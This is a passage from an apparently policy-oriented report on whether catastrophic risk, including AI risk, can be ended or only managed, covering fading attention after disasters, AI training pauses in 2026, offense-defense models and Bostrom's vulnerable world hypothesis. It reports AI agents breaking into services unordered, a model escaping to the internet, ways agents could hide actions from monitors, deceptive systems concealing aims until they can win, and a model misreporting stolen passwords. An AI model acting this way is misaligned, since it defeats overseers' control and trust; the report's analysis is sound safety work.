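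Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, even when nobody has done any prevention. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After ten years without one, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 45%, and after thirty years to 37%. Halving a budget after a quiet decade cuts it much more than the evidence justifies.

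Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses often make people less alert, even though they show how a disaster could happen. In one experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Only 13% chose to drive, compared with three quarters of those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, although the stated odds were the same.

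Their later work on hurricanes, with Matthew Cronin, found that people became less willing to buy insurance when they heard only that a house had escaped damage. They became more willing when the account included signs of how close the damage had come.

### How fast concern falls

The best measurements of how attention fades come from flood insurance. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) followed thousands of American communities and found that the number of policies per person rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily to its old level over about nine years. People in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had also bought more insurance, though the increase was only about a third as large. The pattern is consistent with people updating their beliefs sensibly but forgetting, or never having known about, older floods.

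Carolyn Kousky (2017) found that flood insurance policies rose 7% in counties hit by hurricanes, and that the increase faded within three years. Most of the increase came from a rule requiring people who receive federal disaster aid to buy insurance, so fear can explain only part of it.

Forgetting at this speed would seriously weaken any settlement that relied on alarm. If a disaster strikes at random about once a century and people stay alert for nine years after each one, they are alert only 9% of the time. If it strikes about once a decade, they are alert 59% of the time. So fear can sustain protection against frequent, moderate harm, but gives little against rare and terrible harm. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so warnings would have to come from smaller accidents.

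Funding for epidemics has risen and fallen faster. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved about $5.4 billion, part of it to help poorer countries detect outbreaks. By early 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to scale back that work in 39 of 49 countries because the money was running out. Covid-19 appeared less than two years later.

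In 2021 a panel advising the G20 governments asked for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for pandemic preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 and had raised roughly $3 billion in total by 2025, a fifth of what the panel had requested for a single year. In August 2025, less than five years after the first Covid vaccines, the American health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. International aid for health fell by about a fifth that year, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the United States, its largest funder, left in January 2026.

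The cuts came too soon after Covid for forgetting to explain them. Many voters resented the lockdowns and vaccine rules, and some politicians were hostile to all foreign aid. Emergency measures can therefore worsen the neglect by creating opponents as well as boredom.

WHO members began negotiating a pandemic agreement in 2021, when fear of the pandemic was fresh. That fear had faded by the time they adopted the agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. They postponed a decision on its most contested part, an annex on how countries share samples of new pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to the Assembly of May 2026. No country could sign until members had adopted the annex, and sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

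### AI since the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a shock of this kind for AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this pause and a second one, which affected its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

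In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still paused some training after OpenAI did, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anthropic later told investors about another pause, meant to protect its model weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

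In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at eleven days. The last delay in the table, Anthropic's, was not prompted by an incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, along with the transfer of more than 100 additional staff to safety work.

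| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
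| Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

All the pauses were short, though Amodei points out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. The filing lists pauses as a business risk because they could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Once Anthropic has public shareholders, more people will have a reason to object to the next pause.

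The safeguards that came with the pauses are a better test of whether attention lasts, because they cost money every day. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference (the running of models) it monitors. If the monitoring works, it will produce few dramatic results, so a manager short of chips could argue that it is unnecessary. Outsiders can't yet judge how well it works. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found ways agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

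Amodei also pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on those terms and would publish its results.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee whom the company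 has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the work.

The new terms still go well beyond what outsiders had in the summer. The researchers who investigated the July attack got six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo may also publish the limits on its work. But the promise shrank within nine weeks, while public attention was still high. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's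 pledge. The accord's weak common standard had given the company an easier one to meet.

Six companies signed that accord on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The plan had no dates for two months. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no clear penalties and sets no date for finishing an audit.

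In August, OpenAI planned to cut off the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build, from its models because it doubted that the tool's new owner, SpaceX, would respect OpenAI's terms. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI will instead keep supplying the tool and widen access to its Astra models, with stronger protections on their use. This was mainly a dispute between rival companies, so it is weak evidence about whether caution is fading.

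It is too early to expect much fading. If concern about AI declined as steadily as flood insurance take-up does after a flood, it would have lost about a twentieth of its initial rise by December. The quiet part of the cycle has not begun. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, but they covered six months, most of which came before the attack. People were watching companies in the autumn, so what the companies did then is probably close to the most they will do voluntarily.

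Some AI companies seem to understand that attention fades. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI on 9 September that the window was open "for now" and that Congress should pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Amodei was still asking for legislation on 30 November.

### Paying for safety without a fresh scare

Legislators can protect a safety budget when attention fades by deciding in advance where the money will come from, as they do with levies on an industry. But they have often suspended these levies or let them lapse in good times. American banks pay into a fund that insures deposits, but from 1996 to 2006 the law excused most of them because the fund looked full. The financial crisis then pushed the fund almost $21 billion into deficit by the end of 2009. Depositors lost no insured money, and Congress later raised the fund's minimum size.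 The taxes on oil and chemicals that paid for cleaning up toxic waste sites lapsed at the end of 1995. Congress did not restore the chemical taxes until 2021 or the oil tax until 2022.

Standing mandates have a better record in the Netherlands. Dutch water boards raise their own taxes, and the law sets safety standards for dikes and requires regular checks. But a mandate was not enough without a demanding standard. The boards had existed for centuries, and engineers had warned that the dikes were too low, when the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. The country then raised its standards, and since 2013, six decades after the disaster, a national fund has set aside more than €1 billion a year for water safety.

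**Insurance requirements** give somebody a financial reason to keep monitoring a risk. Since 1973, American law has required owners with federally backed mortgages in high-risk flood zones to buy flood insurance. A 2006 RAND study found that only about half of single-family homes in those zones had it, and later research found that the typical policy lasted only two to four years. Requirements on a few large, licensed firms work better. Every American nuclear power plant has had to carry liability insurance since 1957, its insurers send their own inspectors, and Congress has extended the system to 2065.

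A similar rule for AI developers would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where there is a victim to compensate and a record insurers can use to set premiums. The rule could keep attention on the smaller accidents that give warning of larger ones. Insurers could not price larger accidents the same way, because the nuclear system caps what the industry must pay, and after a catastrophe there might be no insurer left and nobody to file a claim.

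## Problems that are managed and never solved

Insurers can cover house fires indefinitely without expecting fires to stop. Doctors, software engineers and police also work on disease, hacking and crime without expecting these problems to end. If AI risk were similar, it would matter much less whether the acute risk period ever ended, because people could live with the danger as they live with burglary.

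### Infectious disease

Controlling a disease usually means keeping the average number of people each patient infects below one, so that outbreaks die out even though cases still occur. If that average is R, a single imported case leads to about 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. Where nobody is immune to measles, one patient infects roughly 15 people. If 95% of people are immune, R is 15 × 0.05, or 0.75, and an imported case leads to about four cases. If immunity falls to 90%, R is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. Health workers therefore have to vaccinate nearly all children in every new generation. Canada had prevented sustained spread of measles since 1998, but lost its official measles-free status in November 2025 after the disease had spread continuously for a year.

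Drugs also stop working. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, and the few that survive because of a chance mutation multiply without competition. British doctors began using methicillin in about 1960, and resistant bacteria appeared within a year or two. Chemists have stayed ahead by finding new drugs, but companies earn little from an antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve, so few companies now look for new ones. *Global Burden of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

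Smallpox killed as many as 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to the history magazine Origins, and it is the only human disease ever eradicated. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's 1988 history of the campaign, attributes the success to a combination of features it calls unique among human infections. The virus lived only in people, so it could not return from animals. Patients had a distinctive rash, and infected people without symptoms did not pass the disease on. Nobody carried the virus for long, and one attack gave practically lifelong immunity. The vaccine was effective, easy to give and heat-resistant. The disease was also frightening enough to worry health officials everywhere. The Open University adds that the virus changed little, so the same vaccine worked in every country.

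Even with these advantages, the first attempt failed. In 1959 the WHO's members agreed to eradicate smallpox but set aside no special money, and for years the organisation had at most six medical officers working on it. From 1967 the programme had $2.4 million a year and eventually more than 100 staff, and the last natural outbreak came in October 1977. Rich countries had already been free of smallpox for two decades, but they still paid for mass vaccination because travellers kept bringing it back. Britain ended routine vaccination in 1971 and the United States in 1972, but governments could not drop the remaining precautions, such as vaccinating travellers, until the disease was gone everywhere.

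The eradication of smallpox has since become less secure. Countries stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, so most people alive have never had the vaccine, and its protection fades in those who have. In 1978 virus from a Birmingham laboratory killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. One American and one Russian laboratory still hold official stocks, which WHO members have repeatedly put off destroying. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington. In 2018 Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, so destroying every known stock of smallpox would no longer rule out its return.

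Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, and keeping it away takes little more than two guarded laboratories and some stored vaccine. That is an exit by the definition used in this report, but eradication also removed the widespread immunity that would limit the damage if smallpox returned. The vaccine turned out to be dangerous for people with HIV, and 360info argues that eradication would have become impossible if HIV had spread widely first.

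### Flaw, patch, new flaw

Unlike smallpox, which hardly changed, software changes every day as programmers write new code, and any large program contains mistakes that could let an intruder in. When somebody reports one, the maker publishes a patch, which users install sooner or later. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack machines that nobody has updated. Microsoft patched the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited in March 2017, but two months later the worm still hit more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. Each new version of a program also brings new flaws, and the main public catalogue listed more than 40,000 in 2024.

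AI has sped up both attacks on software and repairs to it. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although it also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. In 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a stronger model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In the attack on Hugging Face that July, AI agents carried out a serious break-in that nobody had ordered.

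The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the internet has faced a similar problem before. Early worms spread so fast that teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered by paying people to report flaws, improving operating systems and testing programs automatically. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no human could match, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early period was painful and that AI could shift the balance back toward attackers. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which Project Glasswing alone would not protect.

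### Homicide

Homicide has become much rarer over the centuries without approaching zero. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) collects estimates of homicide rates going back to the Middle Ages. In late medieval Europe there were typically between 20 and 40 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and in western Europe today there is about one. Medieval records are patchy, and surgeons now save many victims who would once have died, so violence may have fallen less than deaths did.

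The decline has also reversed at times. Homicide rates roughly doubled in many Western countries between the 1960s and the early 1990s, and the American rate jumped by nearly 30% in 2020 before falling again. No government has a plan to eliminate murder, and voters don't expect one.

### What makes endless work tolerable

People tolerate these problems partly because each failure does limited damage. A murder is terrible, but the rest of society survives it. As explained earlier, humanity's chance of lasting forever is zero unless all future hazards add up to a finite sum. That rule applies to disasters that can happen only once, not to burglary, which a society can survive at a constant rate indefinitely.

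The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021. A yearly chance of about one in 17,000 that everyone dies would cause the same number of deaths on average. Humanity could survive 10,000 years of murder at that rate, but over the same period the equivalent extinction risk would add up to about a 44% chance that everyone dies.

The failures are also largely independent. If a country has about 600 unconnected killings a year, chance alone will usually move the total by only 25 or so, so the police can plan their work and notice when something has changed. Unaffected places can help the affected ones. Failures are least independent in computing, where millions of machines run the same programs. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once.

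Societies learn from frequent failures. Doctors compare treatments, cities compare policing methods, and security engineers study recent break-ins. They would have little to study if failures were rare or if people did not survive them.

### AI catastrophe by the same measure

Most misuse of AI tools resembles ordinary crime. A country can recover from fraud, extortion and even an attack on its power grid. Engineered disease is the hardest case, because one release could spread worldwide. Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of superintelligence, but they think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI tools.

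Incidents of AI misuse are less independent of one another than burglaries are, because many attackers can download the same model and use it against the same software. But attackers have different aims and make different mistakes, and defenders can learn from early attacks if the later ones don't come too quickly.

Loss of control is much harder to manage on all three counts. The damage stays limited only while people can switch off, retrain or replace the system. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they are likely to fail at the same time. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the same attack. People can also learn only from attempts to take control that fail. A system that hid its aims until it expected to win would give no useful warning, and training might remove only the clumsy attempts.

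Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research may show the true risk to be zero, which nobody could establish about nuclear war. They argue that organisations will let an AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by using AI tools and examining a model's internal workings.

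This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally, but a much weaker one to the fear of a deceptive machine, which would also behave well in minor roles. The Hugging Face agents also broke out during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. But that attack did limited damage and prompted OpenAI to pause some training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from a normal technology.

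### The case for adapting

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how a society could manage AI risk as it manages other dangers. It divides the path to harm into steps. Somebody develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy tries to control development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and reduces the damage at the later steps.

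A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attack harder by hiding its staff's contact details, and the state can deter it with punishment. Training staff and limiting who can open secret files make the emails less likely to succeed. If the criminal does get in, false documents planted on the company's servers reduce what a foreign buyer of the stolen files learns. Backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid might similarly limit the harm from an attack on essential services.

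Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They call a society's ability to keep doing this its resilience. They argue for adaptation on the grounds that training is getting cheaper, safeguards are easy to remove from published models, and restrictions would also block valuable uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, would hamper medical students as well as terrorists.

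In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner compares the falling cost of any given AI ability to a steady fall in the amount of uranium needed to build a nuclear bomb. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore recommends preparing during the delay before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer. Software makers can use that time to build the new ability into their defences, and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying the release of model weights or forecasting abilities before they appear.

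Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on how the sender uses it. Spam filters and secure browsers work in either case, and also against criminals who don't use AI. A policy that relies on keeping AI scarce can fail after one theft or one discovery that makes training cheaper. It would also have to become more intrusive every year, and governments have overreached before. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

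All these writers acknowledge limits to adaptation. Toner doesn't expect it to work if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less hopeful that it can protect against AI takeover. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as competition authorities break up monopolies, but this assumes the agencies are still able to. They also warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody stops them early.

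The buffer may be too short in any case, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year. Two months after the release of the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, many organisations still hadn't installed it, and Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience depends on many agencies working well together, which the American government does poorly. Public funding for resilience also tends to disappear after each scare.

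### When defence arrives late

Scher and colleagues accept that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by defending and adapting, but they expect this to fail with advanced AI. They think some kinds of attack, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and impractical to stop. Other defenses may eventually succeed but come too late. Securing all essential computer systems may be possible, for example, but AI able to attack them will probably arrive before that work is finished.

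Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They suggest that extra investment may help the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the enemy can walk around it, but a wall along the whole border can do a great deal.

Their model of hacking assumes a program with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and on average their number is

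S = A × (N − D)/N, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws, assuming both sides find the same number. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
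| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. Once the defender finds every flaw, the attacker's capability makes no difference. They also found that defenders gain if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI models.

The average number of usable flaws matters most when each one causes limited damage, as in ordinary hacking. By that measure, going from five flaws found to nine cuts the danger by almost two thirds. If one success would be fatal, the last column matters more, and it barely changes until the defence is perfect. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but software in use always gains new ones. Defenders can approach perfection only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them and get every hospital and power company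 to install the fixes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce an eventual advantage for the defence:

- A fully defended point holds.
- Defenders can afford to cover every point fully.
- Attackers can profit from gaps at lower levels of spending.
- An attack fails overall if it fails at every point.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors launched in huge numbers would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and defenders fire two at every missile, 4% of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains when both sides build more.

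They leave pathogens to future work. Defenders do seem to have covered every point in the smallpox campaign, since one vaccine worked everywhere and the virus could not evade it. Against newly designed diseases, defenders would need protection that doesn't depend on knowing the disease in advance, such as clean indoor air or the stockpiled masks that Toner recommends.

Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. That claim depends heavily on how many dangerous technologies appear. If each had an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, the chance of at least one such technology would be 64% after twenty dangerous technologies and 95% after sixty. Many of the technologies that couldn't be defended against might still be survivable, but the chance of encountering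 one that isn't would keep rising as long as people kept inventing dangerous technologies.

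## Whether new dangers stop appearing at technological maturity

If people ran out of things to invent, they would stop discovering weapons that nobody can defend against. Technological maturity is roughly that condition. Nick Bostrom defines it as having capabilities close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could ever achieve. If most of the danger comes from new inventions, the danger might end at technological maturity.

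### Balls in an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

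Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, police would have searched homes for glass. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

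Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

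- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something forbidden.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He describes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable:

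- Destruction becomes too easy (Type-1), as with the home-made nuclear bomb. A harder task also qualifies if it does more harm. If five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
- Powerful states have reason to use a devastating weapon (Type-2a). In the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither side could count on winning by firing first. If they had been easy to track, each side might have attacked for fear that the other would.
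- A great many people each do a little harm (Type-2b). If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might warm the world by 15 or 20°C.
- A technology has a hidden danger that even cautious people miss (Type-0). For example, a physics experiment might convert the Earth into "strange matter".

Physicists think the chance of the last disaster is negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly accepted a risk of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would set off a runaway reaction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced that number.

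Bostrom classifies a careless race to superintelligence as Type-2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless one. If training became cheap enough for small groups, AI would also be a Type-1 danger.

### What an exit would take

Bostrom doubts that people could stop inventing, and thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the next weapon will be. It might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, a range of about four tenfold steps. If each step is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only when the weapon's power falls within a particular twofold range, which happens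 in about 8% of cases.

Bostrom concludes that general protection requires extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officials can send police or a drone. At $140 per person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The system might have to be in place before anyone discovered the danger, because there could be only a few hours' warning.

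People living under such monitoring would have left the semi-anarchic condition, but the danger would return whenever the monitoring stopped. The acute period would end only if monitoring became as routine as supplying clean water.

### The urn as arithmetic

If each new technology has an independent chance p of being ruinous, humanity survives n new technologies with probability (1 − p)^n. The table assumes that p is one in a thousand and that five important technologies appear each year.

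| New technologies | Years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 90% |
| 500 | 100 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.005% |

In this model, if only 500 technologies are left to find, the chance of survival falls to 61% and then stops falling, because whoever finds the last one safely faces no more step risk (danger from making a transition). The result is the same whether that takes twenty years or two hundred. If there is always another technology to find, ruin is eventually certain.

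The answer depends heavily on p, the probability that a new invention is a black ball. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay that defends free and rapid progress against Bostrom, suggests at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones. At that rate, a million inventions would add only a 0.2% risk. But inferring such a low rate with 95% confidence would require about 1.5 billion past inventions, none of them black balls, and future inventions would have to resemble them.

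People also can't assume that a disaster would already have happened by chance if it were easy to cause. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight, because burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how people who understand matter could deliberately create dangerous arrangements of it that random natural processes had never produced.

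### What people still have when the urn is empty

At technological maturity, few new dangers would appear, but people would still have every destructive technology they had invented. Suppose that ten of the 500 technologies in the example caused no disaster when they appeared, but that each carries a 0.01% chance a year of somebody using it to end civilisation. Together they add a state risk (danger that builds up with time) of about 0.1% a year. Even if a civilisation invented all 500 technologies safely, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years. The chance today of doing both is 22%.

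Technological maturity would end the invention of better defences as well as better weapons, so the hazard could keep falling only if people built more of the defences they already had or ran their institutions better. The compute needed to train a dangerous AI system would also stop falling, but only at its lowest level, when the most people could afford it.

A mature world would therefore be safe only if defence were easier than attack, or if somebody reliably prevented misuse. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that defence would win, because every dangerous technology has an antidote. Vaccines and protective equipment would defeat a manufactured plague, and people could survive nuclear bombs that were easy to make by living far apart. On this view, a civilisation with every technology would be safe, and the danger lies in discovering a harmful technology before its antidote.

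A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as using it. An attacker needs to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. The author replied that a defence counts as an antidote only if it is cheap enough. For example, a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine that costs $1 a dose. This makes the claim true by definition but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. With a contagious disease, the attacker pays for only the first few infections, while a $1 vaccine for everybody costs about $8 billion and might not work against the next virus.

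Bostrom allows that destruction could still have the advantage over protection at technological maturity. He calls the world permanently vulnerable if no technology can protect against a weapon and people can still make it.

A technology can also become more dangerous long after its discovery. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Smallpox would do more harm now than in 1970 because fewer people are immune. New dangers could therefore appear even after every technology had been discovered.

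### Whether the urn has a bottom

The physical argument for a finite urn is that a limited amount of matter and energy can take only a limited number of distinguishable forms, so only a finite number of devices are possible. But that number is too large for the limit to matter in practice. There are about 10^130 possible protein chains of 100 links, with each link one of 20 standard types, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those proteins would do nothing useful or harmful, but nobody could check them all. Nielsen thinks it almost obvious that people will never discover most possible technologies, however intelligent they become.

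*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) gives a reason to expect invention to speed up before any limit slows it down. In its model, new items are combinations of existing ones, so each invention adds material for the next. The number of distinct items grows slowly for a long time, then grows without bound within a finite time. Real inventors would run short of time and materials before that happened, so the model is more a description of the past than a forecast.

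Productivity could therefore level off while some dangerous technologies remained undiscovered. Civilization would then be technologically mature by Bostrom's definition, but someone could still discover what he calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Humanity could survive drawing from an endless urn if black balls, the ruinous technologies, become rarer fast enough. Suppose the chance that a new technology is ruinous starts at one in a thousand and halves after every 500 technologies. The risks then add up to a finite total, and humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving however long it keeps inventing. Black balls could become rarer if the laws of nature allow only a few ways to release enormous energy or spread a lethal agent, and people find those early. I think that is more plausible for bombs than for germs, which can change in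 many ways, or for AI, which can itself invent things.

### Choosing what to draw

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones. This makes sense only if people can guess how dangerous a technology is before developing it. Laser separation of uranium, for example, is an obvious one to avoid because it would make bomb material easier to produce. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, with colours that represent how dangerous they are. To allow for some foresight, he adds that the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour, and that elastic bands tie some of them together, so drawing one pulls out others.

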